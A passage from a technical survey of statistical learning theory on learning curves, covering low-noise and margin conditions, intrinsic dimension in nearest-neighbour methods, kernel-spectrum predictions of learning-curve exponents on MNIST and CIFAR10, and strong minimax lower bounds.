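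The total amount of noise matters less than whether some labels are nearly coin tosses. Devroye and Lugosi's worst-case rate, √(Lv/n), depends on L, the lowest error in the class (not the logarithm above). If a quarter of the labels are wrong at every input, then L = 1/4 and h = 1/2. With v = 10 and n = 100,000, their rate is 0.005, while v/(nh) is 0.0002, before constants and logarithms. The two results are compatible because Devroye and Lugosi's hard sources contain labels that get closer to coin tosses as n grows, and a fixed margin h excludes those sources.

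### Closing the logarithmic gap

For a VC class under the low-noise condition, the known lower bound was (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), while the upper bound for ERM had an extra factor of log(n/v) inside the power. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) closed this gap after twenty years with an algorithm that matches the lower bound.

Their algorithm separates inputs by how noisy their labels are. It first keeps the rules with nearly the fewest training errors. If two of these rules disagree on many inputs, the labels there must be noisy, because otherwise one of the rules would have made clearly more errors. The algorithm sets those inputs aside and repeats the process on them at a higher noise level. After about log log(n/v) rounds, it runs ERM separately in each region and outputs a single rule from the class that does nearly as well in each region as that region's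 ERM rule.

This settles the optimal rate but has little direct bearing on measured learning curves. For α = 1, the proof assumes that n is at least of order 12^24 (about 10^26) times v, so that the sample is large enough for every step.

The condition also appears outside ordinary classification. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses it for active learning with neural networks, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Without a low-noise condition, active learning saves no labels compared with passive learning in the worst case. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the condition to analyse detectors trained partly on synthetic anomalies.

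### Smooth boundaries

A VC class is often too small to contain the best possible rule. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal aggregation of classifiers in statistical learning*, therefore allowed larger families of regions where the best rule can predict 1. Let the logarithm of the number of regions needed to approximate the whole family to within ε grow as ε^(−ρ). For ρ between 0 and 1, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, give the resulting rate for ERM as

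**n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)).**

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the rate for VC classes. With α = 1, the exponent is 0.67 at ρ = 0 and 0.57 at ρ = 1/2. For a boundary of smoothness s in D coordinates, ρ = (D − 1)/s, so for images with 784 pixels, ρ is below 1 only if s is above 783.

Audibert and Tsybakov's own results replace smoothness of the boundary with smoothness of m. Their learner estimates m by local averaging (more precisely, by fitting polynomials locally) and predicts 1 where the estimate is at least 1/2. It can be wrong at x only if the estimate misses m(x) by at least |m(x) − 1/2|. For smoothness s, the estimate's typical error is δ = n^(−s/(2s+D)), and much larger errors are exponentially unlikely. Nearly all mistakes therefore fall where m(x) is within a few multiples of δ of 1/2. Those inputs have probability of order δ^α and cost of order δ each, so the excess error is of order

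**δ^(1+α) = n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+D)).**

Low noise thus multiplies the exponent by 1 + α. This rate holds only if the inputs have a density bounded away from zero on the region they occupy. Without that condition, the best exponent is (1 + α)s/((2 + α)s + D), which never exceeds 1.

Audibert and Tsybakov show that the formula gives exponents above 1 only for unusual sources. If α times the smaller of s and 1 exceeds 1, m cannot cross 1/2 inside the region of inputs, because a smooth function takes values near 1/2 around any point where it crosses. One of their examples is m(x) = 1/2 − C‖x‖², where α = D/2 and the best rule predicts 0 almost everywhere.

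For a Lipschitz m that crosses 1/2 in this way, α is at most 1 and the exponent is at most 2/(2 + D). With 784 coordinates, this limit is about 0.0025, so clean labels alone do not overcome the curse of dimensionality.

### When a hard margin gives exponential decay

A hard margin alone gives a rate of 1/n, as in the last row of the table. In that case, the learner still has to locate the jump from 0.1 to 0.9, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to it.

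Audibert and Tsybakov obtain exponential decay by also assuming that m has some smoothness, however little. A continuous m cannot cross 1/2 without taking the excluded values around it, so in practice a region without inputs has to separate the two sides. The learner can then use a window of fixed size, small enough that the average of m within it stays on the correct side of 1/2. With such a window, only an unlucky set of labels can cause an error, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of examples in the window.

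Suppose that labels are right 90% of the time, inputs are spread evenly over intervals of probability 0.1, and each interval lies on one side of the corridor. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote of the N labels in an interval is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.32N). Averaging over the random number of examples in an interval gives about e^(−0.027n), or roughly 10^(−6) at n = 500. In ten dimensions, cubes with side 0.1 have probability 10^(−10) each, and the same calculation gives about e^(−2.7×10^(−11)n), which falls substantially only after tens of billions of examples.

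Bousquet and colleagues want a general theory of which classes are learnable, so the extra assumptions behind such rates are a drawback for them. But those assumptions help explain why two sources have different learning curves, because they identify something that can differ between the sources.

### Intrinsic dimension

The inputs in a dataset may have many coordinates but vary in few directions. In *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Kpotufe (2011) defines the local dimension at x by how quickly the probability of a ball around x falls as the ball shrinks. The input distribution has dimension k near x if, for some constant C, multiplying the radius of any small ball around x by ε < 1 leaves at least ε^k/C of its probability.

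Data spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface satisfy this definition, as long as the surface does not bend too sharply. Vectors with at most k nonzero coordinates also satisfy it, even if different vectors use different coordinates. The dimension can also vary from place to place, as when a dataset combines several surfaces.

The rate follows from a calculation like the one for cubes. Let j be the number of neighbours the estimate averages (k now stands for dimension), and suppose the target is Lipschitz.

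- **Variance.** The average of j noisy labels has variance of order 1/j.
- **Bias.** A ball of radius r around x has probability of order r^k, so the j-th nearest example lies at a distance of about (j/n)^(1/k). The squared bias is at most of order (j/n)^(2/k).

The two terms balance when j is of order n^(2/(2+k)), and the squared error at x is then of order

**n^(−2/(2+k)).**

The number of coordinates D does not appear, because the estimate depends on the inputs only through the distances between them. In the earlier example with 784 coordinates and inputs along one edge of the cube, k = 1 and the exponent is 2/3.

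For k = 15, which is close to some estimates for handwritten digits, the exponent is 2/17, or about 0.118, compared with 0.0025 for D = 784. At n = 60,000, the factor n^(−2/(2+k)) is 0.27 instead of 0.97, so the bound falls noticeably within a feasible sample. Learning is still slow, since halving the bound takes about 360 times as many examples and a tenfold reduction takes about 300 million times as many.

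Kpotufe also proved a matching lower bound. If the inputs have dimension k everywhere, no learner can guarantee a faster rate for all Lipschitz targets, whatever the shape of the space the inputs occupy. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) extends the upper bound to other degrees of smoothness s and to the largest error over all inputs on a smooth surface. The largest error, before squaring, is of order n^(−s/(2s+k)) up to logarithmic factors.

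The dimension that determines the rate can change with sample size. Kpotufe's example is a curve wound so tightly that it seems to fill the space around it. When the sample is small, nearest neighbours are further apart than the strands of the curve, and the data behave as if they were high-dimensional. Once the sample is large enough for the neighbours to lie along a single strand, k is 1 and the error bound falls more steeply.

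The gains from low noise and low dimension also combine. Audibert and Tsybakov's argument applies to any estimate of m whose large errors are exponentially unlikely. If a local average meets this condition at the rate for dimension k, the exponent for classification becomes s(1 + α)/(2s + k). With s = 1 and k = 15, the exponent is 0.059 without a noise condition and 0.118 with α = 1.

### What a sample can verify

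We cannot verify either property from a finite sample. Suppose we start with the source whose labels are right 90% of the time and make the labels almost coin tosses, with m(x) = 0.500001, on a set of inputs with total probability 10^(−6). The hard margin h falls from 0.8 to 0.000002. But a sample of 10,000 examples has a 0.99 probability of containing none of the altered inputs, so no test could reliably detect the change.

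The change barely affects the bound, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Step 1 of the derivation now gives d ≤ e/0.8 + 10^(−6), and the bound at n = 10,000 is still 0.0050. More generally, the bound at a given n requires the low-noise condition only for t above some cut-off. In the table's α = 1 row, the cut-off is about 0.1 at n = 10,000 and 0.02 at n = 1,000,000.

Even this weaker requirement isn't easy to check, because a sample usually contains only one label for each input, so estimating how close m(x) is to 1/2 requires a further assumption such as smoothness. Estimating the dimension k is also difficult. Kpotufe noted that a learner would need the exact dimension to choose the optimal number of neighbours, but knew of no finite-sample result that guarantees an exact estimate.

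### Faster rates without knowing the property

A learner often doesn't need to know α or k, which is the best reply to the problem of certification. The simplest example is ERM, which chooses a rule with the fewest training errors and uses α only in the analysis. The same algorithm therefore has a rate with exponent 1/2, 2/3 or 1, depending on the source.

Adaptation is harder when the right class is also unknown. Tsybakov constructed a classifier that adapts to both the noise and the complexity of the boundary, and attains the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor. Lecué (2007), in *Simultaneous adaptation to the margin and to complexity in classification*, adapted to both by combining classifiers with exponential weights. By contrast, the algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues needs the noise parameters as inputs. They leave open whether an adaptive learner can attain the optimal rate without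 the logarithmic factor.

Kpotufe gives a rule for choosing how many neighbours to use at a point x when the data's intrinsic dimension k is unknown. The rule uses the distances from x to its neighbours. As j increases, the variance term, roughly 1/j, falls, and the squared distance to the j-th neighbour rises. The rule scales the variance term by a logarithmic factor and chooses the j where the two cross. Neighbours are closer in low-dimensional data, so the crossing comes at a larger j. The number chosen is of order n^(2/(2+k)), which at n = 60,000 is about 1,500 for k = 1 and fewer than four for k = 15. The resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate for k.

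The guarantee is less local than it sounds, though, because it concerns the dimension of a ball around x whose probability exceeds 6C·n^(−1/3), for a constant C ≥ 1. At n = 60,000, that ball must contain more than 15% of the distribution.

Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, apply the same idea to neural networks. They train a separate small network on the nearest neighbours of each new input x. They choose the number of neighbours with a method that Oleg Lepski introduced around 1990, which accepts the largest neighbourhood whose estimate is statistically indistinguishable from those of all smaller ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error at x has the rate n^(−2s/(2s+k)) for smoothness s ≤ 1, and the method adapts to the local values of both s and k. Samory Kpotufe and Vikas Garg had achieved this for kernel estimates in 2013. Any method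 that adapts to unknown smoothness at individual points must lose a logarithmic factor.

Banerjee and Sarkar tested 1,000 noisy examples of a function that oscillates rapidly near 0 and slowly elsewhere. A single network trained on the whole sample smoothed away the rapid oscillations and had a median squared error of 0.023 over 50 datasets. Networks trained on the five nearest neighbours reduced this to 0.003. Using five neighbours gave a visibly rough fit where the function was smooth, while using twenty missed the oscillations near 0. This supports choosing the number of neighbours locally, although the experiment only compared fixed numbers. The inputs were one-dimensional, so the experiment doesn't test adaptation to k.

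An adaptive learner's curve falls faster on a favourable source, but the person using it doesn't know how favourable the source is. Unlike a VC bound, the theorem therefore doesn't provide a sample size in advance.

### A smaller worst case

These are still worst-case results, but for a smaller family of distributions. Audibert and Tsybakov, and Massart and Nédélec, bound the largest error over all sources with given noise parameters, and the matching lower bounds allow the hardest source to change with n. In Kpotufe's lower bound, the input distribution can stay the same, but the target may change with n. The exponents therefore describe the upper envelope of the learning curves in each family.

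Two sources in the same family can have very different learning curves. The noiseless thresholds with and without a gap both have α = ∞, v = 1 and k = 1, but the midpoint learner's error falls exponentially only if there is a gap. The two sources differ in the width of the corridor, which α and k do not measure.

Predicting the learning curve for a particular source and learner requires information about how the target varies across the data, as well as the dimension of the inputs. For example, if the true regression function is constant, the average of all n labels has squared error σ²/n in any dimension, where σ² is the noise variance. Kpotufe's rule sets the number of neighbours from distances alone, so even on this target it averages only about n^(2/(2+k)) labels, ignoring logarithms, and its error falls as n^(−2/(2+k)). With k = 15 and n = 60,000, that error is about 0.27σ², compared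 with 0.000017σ² for the average of all labels.

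## Learning curves calculated from a kernel's spectrum

Statistical physicists specify a model of the data, including the target, and calculate a given learner's average error at each n, instead of bounding the largest error in a family of sources. The result estimates the learning curve itself, so it can be too low as well as too high. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) does this for kernel regression, which is simple enough to give explicit formulas.

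### Kernel regression and its modes

A kernel K(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs. Two common choices are the Laplace kernel, e^(−‖x − z‖/h), and the Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x − z‖²/(2h²)), where h sets the distance over which similarity fades. Kernel regression predicts the label at x with a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs. It chooses the weights to minimise

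Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + μ‖f‖².

The first term is the training error. The norm ‖f‖ measures how rough f is, as defined by the kernel, and the constant μ, called the ridge, sets the penalty for roughness. As μ shrinks to zero, a limit called "ridgeless" regression, the solution becomes the least rough function that fits every label exactly.

To calculate the error, Bordelon and colleagues split the target into modes. A mode is an eigenfunction of the kernel, a function φᵢ that satisfies

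E[K(x, z)·φᵢ(z)] = λᵢ·φᵢ(x),

where the average is over inputs z from the data distribution P. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … form the spectrum. They depend on P as well as on K, so the same kernel has different spectra on different sources. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the modes of a Laplace kernel are sines and cosines, and higher frequencies have smaller eigenvalues.

We can write the target as a sum of modes, Σ cᵢφᵢ. If the learner misses mode i completely, the error left in that mode is cᵢ². The target's roughness is ‖f‖² = Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ, so the learner must add more roughness to fit a given coefficient when the mode's eigenvalue is small.

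### Which modes the learner gets first

For labels without noise, Bordelon and colleagues' formula for the expected error in mode i is equivalent to

**Eᵢ = A · cᵢ² · (κ/(κ + λᵢ))².**

The factor A is the same for every mode and reflects random variation between samples. The threshold κ is the solution of

n = μ/κ + Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ).

Almost no error remains in modes with eigenvalues far above κ, while nearly all of it remains in modes with eigenvalues far below κ. As n grows, κ falls, and the learner learns the modes roughly in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the ridgeless case, each mode well above κ adds almost 1 to the sum, and each mode well below κ adds almost nothing. About n modes therefore lie above κ, and κ is of the same order as λₙ.

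Suppose λᵢ = i^(−2) and n = 100, with no ridge. Then κ is about 0.00024 and A is about 2. The squared fraction in the formula is about 0.0006 for mode 10, 0.50 for mode 100 and 0.99 for mode 1,000.

If many modes share an eigenvalue, the learner acquires them together and the curve falls in stages. In one experiment, Bordelon and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel on inputs with 20 normally distributed coordinates, which gives 20 first-degree modes and 210 second-degree modes. With a small ridge, the error dropped sharply near n = 20 and n = 210. A larger ridge smoothed the drops away.

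The same formula applies to some neural networks. If the layers are infinitely wide and start from suitable random weights, gradient descent learns the same function as ridgeless regression with the neural tangent kernel. Bordelon and colleagues found that networks with layers of 500 to 10,000 units followed the calculated curves closely on artificial data. The calculation also matched a network trained on subsets drawn from 8,000 MNIST images. For that test they computed the coefficients cᵢ from the labels of all 8,000 images, including those held out for testing, so the match supports the explanation but isn't a forecast from the training data.

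### The error left in the tail

Suppose λᵢ falls as i^(−a) and cᵢ² as i^(−b), with b > 1. In the ridgeless case κ is of order n^(−a), and the total error has two parts.

1. **Modes ranked beyond n.** The learner misses these almost completely. They contribute the tail of the target, Σ i^(−b) over i > n, which is about n^(−(b−1))/(b − 1).
2. **Modes ranked up to n.** Each keeps an error of about cᵢ²·(κ/λᵢ)², and together these add n^(−2a)·Σ i^(2a−b) over i ≤ n. If b − 1 < 2a, the last few modes dominate the sum and the total is again of order n^(−(b−1)). If b − 1 > 2a, the first few modes dominate and the total is of order n^(−2a).

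The exponent of the learning curve is therefore

**β = min(b − 1, 2a).**

In the first regime, the error falls as n^(−(b−1)), so the kernel affects the exponent only through the modes it defines and their order. If the ridge is instead fixed and positive, κ is about μ/n, the learner acquires only about n^(1/a) modes, and the exponent is divided by a.

On the circle, the Laplace kernel has a = 2. The exponent then depends on how smooth the target is:

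| Target on the circle | cᵢ² falls as | β | Error falls between n = 100 and n = 1,000 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps between two values | i^(−2) | 1 | 10 |
| Continuous, with sharp corners | i^(−4) | 3 | 1,000 |
| A single sine wave | zero beyond one mode | 4 | 10,000 |

We can check these exponents because ridgeless regression with this kernel nearly joins neighbouring examples with straight lines. At a jump, the line is wrong by an amount that does not shrink with n, over a stretch of length about 1/n, which gives a squared error of order 1/n. At a corner, it is wrong by about 1/n over the same length, which gives n^(−3). On a smooth target, it is wrong by about 1/n² everywhere, which gives n^(−4). The three learning curves come from the same inputs, learner and spectrum, and differ only in the target's coefficients.

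### An exact result for random targets

Bordelon and colleagues derived their result by adding one example at a time and replacing the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, but they did not bound the resulting error. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, proved the exponent for a more restricted model. Their target is a Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. One kernel, the "teacher", gives the covariance between those values, and the learner uses another, the "student". Both kernels depend only on the distance between inputs, and the n training inputs form a regular lattice in a D-dimensional cube.

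The relevant property of each kernel is how fast its Fourier transform decays at high frequency ω. If the teacher's decays as ‖ω‖^(−τ_T) and the student's as ‖ω‖^(−τ_S), the average squared error falls as n^(−β) with

**β = min(τ_T − D, 2τ_S)/D.**

The proof uses the spacing between lattice points, which is proportional to n^(−1/D). Waves much finer than this spacing look the same on the lattice as slower waves, so the learner observes only the sum of a slow component and its fine "aliases". It divides that sum between them in proportion to the student's Fourier transform. This causes two kinds of error:

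- The learner can't recover the target's components above frequency n^(1/D). Their total power is the integral of ω^(D−1−τ_T) from n^(1/D) upwards, which is of order n^(−(τ_T−D)/D).
- It wrongly assigns a small share of each slow component to the aliases. This share is of order n^(−τ_S/D), and its square gives the other term.

The result agrees with the general formula. About ω^D modes have frequency below ω, so the mode of rank i has a frequency of about i^(1/D). Hence a = τ_S/D and b = τ_T/D, and substituting these into min(b − 1, 2a) gives the theorem's exponent.

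A Laplace kernel has τ = D + 1. When it is both teacher and student, β = min(1, 2D + 2)/D = 1/D. A Gaussian kernel's Fourier transform falls faster than any power, so a Gaussian teacher has infinite τ_T. With a Laplace student, β is then 2(D + 1)/D.

| D | β, Laplace teacher | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error | β, Gaussian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 64 | 2.3 |
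| 15 | 0.067 | 33,000 | 2.1 |
| 784 | 0.0013 | 10^236 | 2.0 |

Because the Laplace teacher's targets are rough, the learner faces the full curse of dimensionality. The learning-curve exponent β stays above 2 in any dimension with the Gaussian teacher, whose targets are infinitely smooth. In general, a target with smoothness s = (τ_T − D)/2 has β = 2s/D when the student is smooth enough. The resulting rate, n^(−2s/D), is the square of Kohler's best guaranteed rate for noiseless labels, which is n^(−s/D) for the unsquared error.

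Real inputs don't form a lattice, so Spigler and colleagues also ran simulations with training inputs drawn at random from spheres of various dimensions. The fitted exponents approached the theorem's values as n grew. They conjecture that the theorem also holds for random inputs, because the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as n^(−1/D) in both cases. Earlier work in geostatistics proves the one-dimensional case.

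### Measured exponents for MNIST and CIFAR10

Spigler and colleagues then measured learning curves on images. They divided the MNIST digits into odd and even, and the ten CIFAR10 categories into two groups of five, labelling the two classes in each dataset 1 and −1. They used Laplace and Gaussian kernels for both regression and classification, averaged the curves over 400 runs, and fitted the exponent over the last tenfold increase in n. The exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10, with little difference between the kernels or the two tasks.

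To predict the exponents, they estimated b by kernel principal component analysis. They computed the kernel between every pair of images in a large set and found the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which approximate the modes. They then projected the labels onto the eigenvectors to get the coefficients. The sum of the squared coefficients beyond rank n closely followed the shape of the measured learning curve. The estimates of b were 1.36 for MNIST and 1.07 for CIFAR10, which gave predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07.

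| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates, D | 784 | 3,072 |
| Guarantee for Lipschitz targets, 1/D | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| Predicted from kernel principal components | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| **Measured exponent** | **0.4** | **0.1** |
| Guarantee if the target lies in the kernel's function space | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two guarantees come from earlier theory, and the Lipschitz one is far too pessimistic. The guarantee of 1/2 assumes that the target lies in the kernel's function space, meaning that ‖f‖ is finite. This requires Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ to converge, so b must exceed a + 1. Since a is at least 1 for these kernels, b would have to be above 2, but it is well below 2 for both datasets.

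The spectral prediction is much better than either guarantee, but small differences between exponents matter when the exponents are small. Halving the error on CIFAR10 takes about 1,000 times as many examples at β = 0.1 and about 20,000 times as many at β = 0.07. The calculation also requires labels for more than n examples, and someone with those labels could measure the learning curve directly. It is therefore mainly useful for explaining the curve. For example, CIFAR10 is harder than MNIST for these kernels because more of the variation in its labels lies in modes of high rank.

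### Effective dimension

If D were the number of pixels, the relation β = 2s/D would require a smoothness s of about 157 for MNIST and 154 for CIFAR10, which Spigler and colleagues considered implausible. In their theory, dimension matters only through the distance from an example to its nearest neighbour, which falls as n^(−1/k) for data of intrinsic dimension k. They measured that distance in random subsets of each dataset and found k to be about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR10. Replacing D with k lowers the required smoothness to 3 for MNIST and about 1.8 for CIFAR10.

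Even these values are hard to take literally, because the labels jump between 1 and −1. The jumps do little harm if few images lie near them. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, modelled this with an input density that vanishes as x^χ at distance x from the boundary between the classes. Near the boundary, neighbouring examples are then about n^(−1/(k+χ)) apart. The learner makes most of its errors within that distance of the boundary, a region with probability of order

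n^(−(1+χ)/(k+χ)).

With k = 35 and χ = 1.5, the values used for CIFAR10, the exponent is 0.068. A low density of data between the classes thus helps, as a gap did for threshold rules, although here the density decreases gradually.

### Label noise and worst-case rates

Classical theory describes the same problem with two conditions. The **capacity condition** limits how slowly the eigenvalues fall, as the exponent a does here. The **source condition** limits how much of the target lies in modes with small eigenvalues, by requiring Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ^(2r) to be finite for some r ≥ 0. A larger r means an easier target, and r = 1/2 puts it in the kernel's function space. In 2007 Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito gave the optimal worst-case rates under these conditions. For r up to 1 and the best choice of ridge, the excess error falls as

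n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)).

For a target with power-law coefficients, 2ar corresponds to b − 1, so the exponent is (b − 1)/b. With b = 1.36, the exponent is 0.26 instead of 0.36. Spigler and colleagues attributed such gaps to the difference between typical and worst-case performance.

In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021), Cui, Loureiro and colleagues showed that the difference comes from label noise. The classical rates assume noisy labels, while Spigler, Bordelon and their respective colleagues had studied noiseless ones. When Cui and colleagues added noise to the typical-case calculation, they recovered the classical exponent.

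A simple argument suggests why typical and worst-case exponents agree without noise. Under the source condition, the worst target for a given n has all its permitted weight in the first mode that the learner misses. The squared coefficient of that mode can be of order λₙ^(2r), or n^(−2ar), and the tail of a power-law target has the same exponent. The worst target changes with n, but in this case the error on a fixed target can fall at nearly the same rate.

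Noise affects the curve only once n is large enough. For b below 2 and the best ridge, the error first falls as n^(−(b−1)), then changes to the slower rate when n^(−(b−1)) reaches the noise variance σ², up to constants. With σ² = 0.01, this happens at about 360,000 examples for b = 1.36 and at more than 10^28 for b = 1.07. Without a ridge, the learner keeps fitting the noise, and the excess error levels off above zero.

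Cui and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the labels of three real datasets. They estimated a and r from the data rather than by fitting the learning curves, and the predicted slopes agreed well with the measured ones. For MNIST with a polynomial kernel, they found a = 1.2 and r = 0.15, so 2ar is 0.36, the value that Spigler and colleagues had predicted. Without a ridge, individual curves on a clothing dataset showed both the initial decline and the later plateau. The evidence was weaker for a dataset of superconducting materials, where the two predicted slopes were too similar to tell apart. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports a similar change of slope for classification on MNIST.

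The classical noisy rate in n and the calculated curve therefore have the same exponent when they use the same information about the source. Calculating the curve from the full spectrum and all the coefficients also gives its constants and any stages.

### Curves with sudden drops

Physicists had also calculated learning curves that drop abruptly, often with the replica method, which has no general proof. Haussler and colleagues turned part of this work into rigorous bounds for finite classes. The usual union bound treats every rule with error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. They instead group the rules by their actual error. If Q(ε) rules have error ε, the expected number of them that fit n examples is

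Q(ε)·(1 − ε)^n.

The first factor measures how many rules could mislead the learner, and the second measures how quickly data eliminate each one. Haussler and colleagues study the limit in which the class of rules and the sample grow together. In that limit, any rule that fits the sample has error at most slightly above the largest ε at which the two effects balance.

Their main example is the Ising perceptron, a half-space through the origin whose N weights are all 1 or −1. The inputs have a spherically symmetric distribution. A rule that differs from the target in j weights has error arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π, and there are C(N, j) such rules. For N = 1,000, rules that differ in 152 weights have error 0.255. On average, about 50,000 of them fit a sample of 1,400 examples, but only about 10^(−8) fit a sample of 1,500. Rules much closer to the target are so few that almost none fit even 1,400 examples.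 For instance, only 1,000 rules differ in a single weight, and each has error 0.02.

The bound therefore falls from about 0.26 to zero at n = 1.448N. The standard bound for this class declines as N/n and guarantees zero error only once n is of order N^(3/2), or about 32,000 examples here. A drop in the bound doesn't prove that the learning curve drops at the same point. Replica calculations put the actual transition at n = 1.245N for a learner that picks a random rule among those that fit, and exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights agree.

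The shape of a learning curve can also depend on the target alone. In one class of rules, each rule outputs 1 if every input in a particular subset of N binary inputs equals 1, and 0 otherwise. All input patterns are equally likely. If the correct label is always 1, each example rules out about half of the inputs that could still be in the subset, so the learner finds the target after about log₂N examples, or ten for N = 1,000. If the correct label is always 0, the bound falls gradually, roughly as a power law.

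Haussler and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. For a wide range of shapes of Q(ε), they constructed classes and sources where some rule that fits the sample has an error close to the upper bound, including the sudden drops. But in a version of the perceptron problem where the target lies outside the class, the drop disappears from the bound once the lowest possible error exceeds about 0.012.

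### Where the spectral calculation fails

Bordelon and colleagues' formula assumes, in effect, that the modes' values at random inputs behave like independent normal variables, and that the error hardly varies between samples. Tomasini and colleagues found a simple case where both assumptions fail. The inputs are one-dimensional, and their density vanishes as |x|^χ near zero. The target is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, and the learner uses a Laplace kernel without a ridge.

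Between the two examples nearest to zero, the learned function is close to a straight line from −1 to 1. It is wrong over an interval whose probability is of order 1/n, and Tomasini and colleagues proved that β = 1 for every χ as a result. They also solved for the spectrum, which gives a predicted exponent of 1 + χ/(χ + 2), or 1.33 for χ = 1. The prediction fails because two examples determine nearly all the error, so the error varies greatly from sample to sample. The modes are also not independent, since all of them take large values near zero, where data are scarce.

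Their argument for higher dimensions is less rigorous, but simulations in two dimensions support it. For χ = 1, it gives these exponents:

| Dimension | Exponent without a ridge | Spectral prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

The discrepancy nearly vanishes by dimension 10, which may explain why the formula works for images despite its false assumptions. A large enough ridge also removes it. Once μ is well above n^(−1/(k+χ)), the learned function near the boundary depends on many examples and the calculation is accurate. On CIFAR10, Tomasini and colleagues likewise saw predictions near the boundary go from unstable to stable as they increased the ridge.

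Other parts of the theory have been proved. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, note that the tail sum is a rigorous lower bound on the average error when the teacher and student kernels are the same. They also prove exponents similar to the ridgeless ones for a ridge that shrinks as n grows, though the proof still assumes that the modes can be treated as Gaussian.

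### Fixed features

Kernel regression uses a kernel chosen before training, and the modes depend only on that kernel and the input distribution. The labels affect the coefficients but not the modes. Favero and colleagues show how much the choice of kernel can matter, using targets that are sums of functions of a few neighbouring coordinates and kernels that compare inputs patch by patch. If each kernel patch contains q coordinates, at least as many as each function in the target depends on, and the kernel is smooth enough, then β = 2s/q, regardless of the total number of coordinates.

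Suppose the input has 30 coordinates, the target depends on groups of three, and s = 1/2. A kernel with patches of three has β = 1/3, so halving the error means multiplying the number of examples by eight. For a kernel that compares all 30 coordinates at once, β = 1/30 and the factor is about a billion. Both learners are trained on the same data, but the second can't adapt its modes to the target's local structure, however many labels it receives.

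A network of finite width can change its internal features during training, and only very wide networks with suitable initial weights behave like a fixed kernel. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that theorems about networks that behave this way may not explain feature learning. A spectrum calculated before training can therefore give the wrong exponent for a network that learns during training to use patches of three.

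## Can one distribution follow the worst-case rate?

The ordinary VC lower bound uses a different hard distribution for each sample size. The upper envelope of the learning curves could therefore follow the rate v/n even if no single curve does. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, asked when a single distribution can keep a learner's error near that rate.

A sequence aₙ is a **strong minimax lower bound** for a class if, for every learner, there is a realizable source on which the learner's expected error is at least aₙ for infinitely many n. The source may depend on the learner, but not on n. The VC dimension alone does not determine whether one source can follow the worst-case rate, since a finite class can have any finite VC dimension and still has a learning curve that decays exponentially on every realizable source.

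### A source that is hard at every scale

Take r separate copies of the interval [0, 1], each with its own threshold, and let a rule give label 1 to everything up to the threshold in each copy. This class has v = r. With inputs uniform over the copies, Antos and Lugosi proved that for every learner there are fixed thresholds such that, for any ε > 0,

**E[er(ĥₙ)] > (1 − ε)·r/(2n) for infinitely many n.**

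The best distribution-free guarantee is v/n, so a single distribution comes within a factor of two of it. For r = 10 and suitable thresholds, the error is at least 1/n with probability at least 0.47 at infinitely many n, so it isn't due to a few very bad samples.

When r = 1 and the threshold is drawn at random, each of its binary digits is a coin toss. After n examples, the learner knows the threshold to within about 1/n, or roughly its first log₂n digits, which is ten digits after 1,000 examples and twenty after a million. However large n is, the next digit is still a coin toss, and it affects the labels of about 1/n of the inputs. The ordinary lower bound, by contrast, uses only v coin tosses, all for inputs with probability about 1/n, and a learner that has seen those inputs has nothing left to learn.

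Averaged over the random threshold, the error of any learner is at least 1/(2(n + 2)) at every n. This does not yet give a single hard source, because different thresholds could be responsible for the average at different n. A simplified version of Antos and Lugosi's argument rules this out:

1. Count only the errors on fresh inputs that have no example between them and a threshold. Among n + 1 inputs in random order, at most 2r are next to a threshold, so these errors have probability at most 2r/(n + 1), whatever the thresholds.
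2. Averaged over random thresholds, the same errors have probability of about r/(2n) or more. No choice of thresholds therefore exceeds the average by more than a factor of about four.
3. At each large n, at least about one seventh of the choices must then have an error above half the average. If fewer did, the average would be too low.
4. Since this happens at every large n, at least about one seventh of the choices have such an error at infinitely many n.

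This gives r/(4n), and Antos and Lugosi get r/(2n) with a sharper limit argument.

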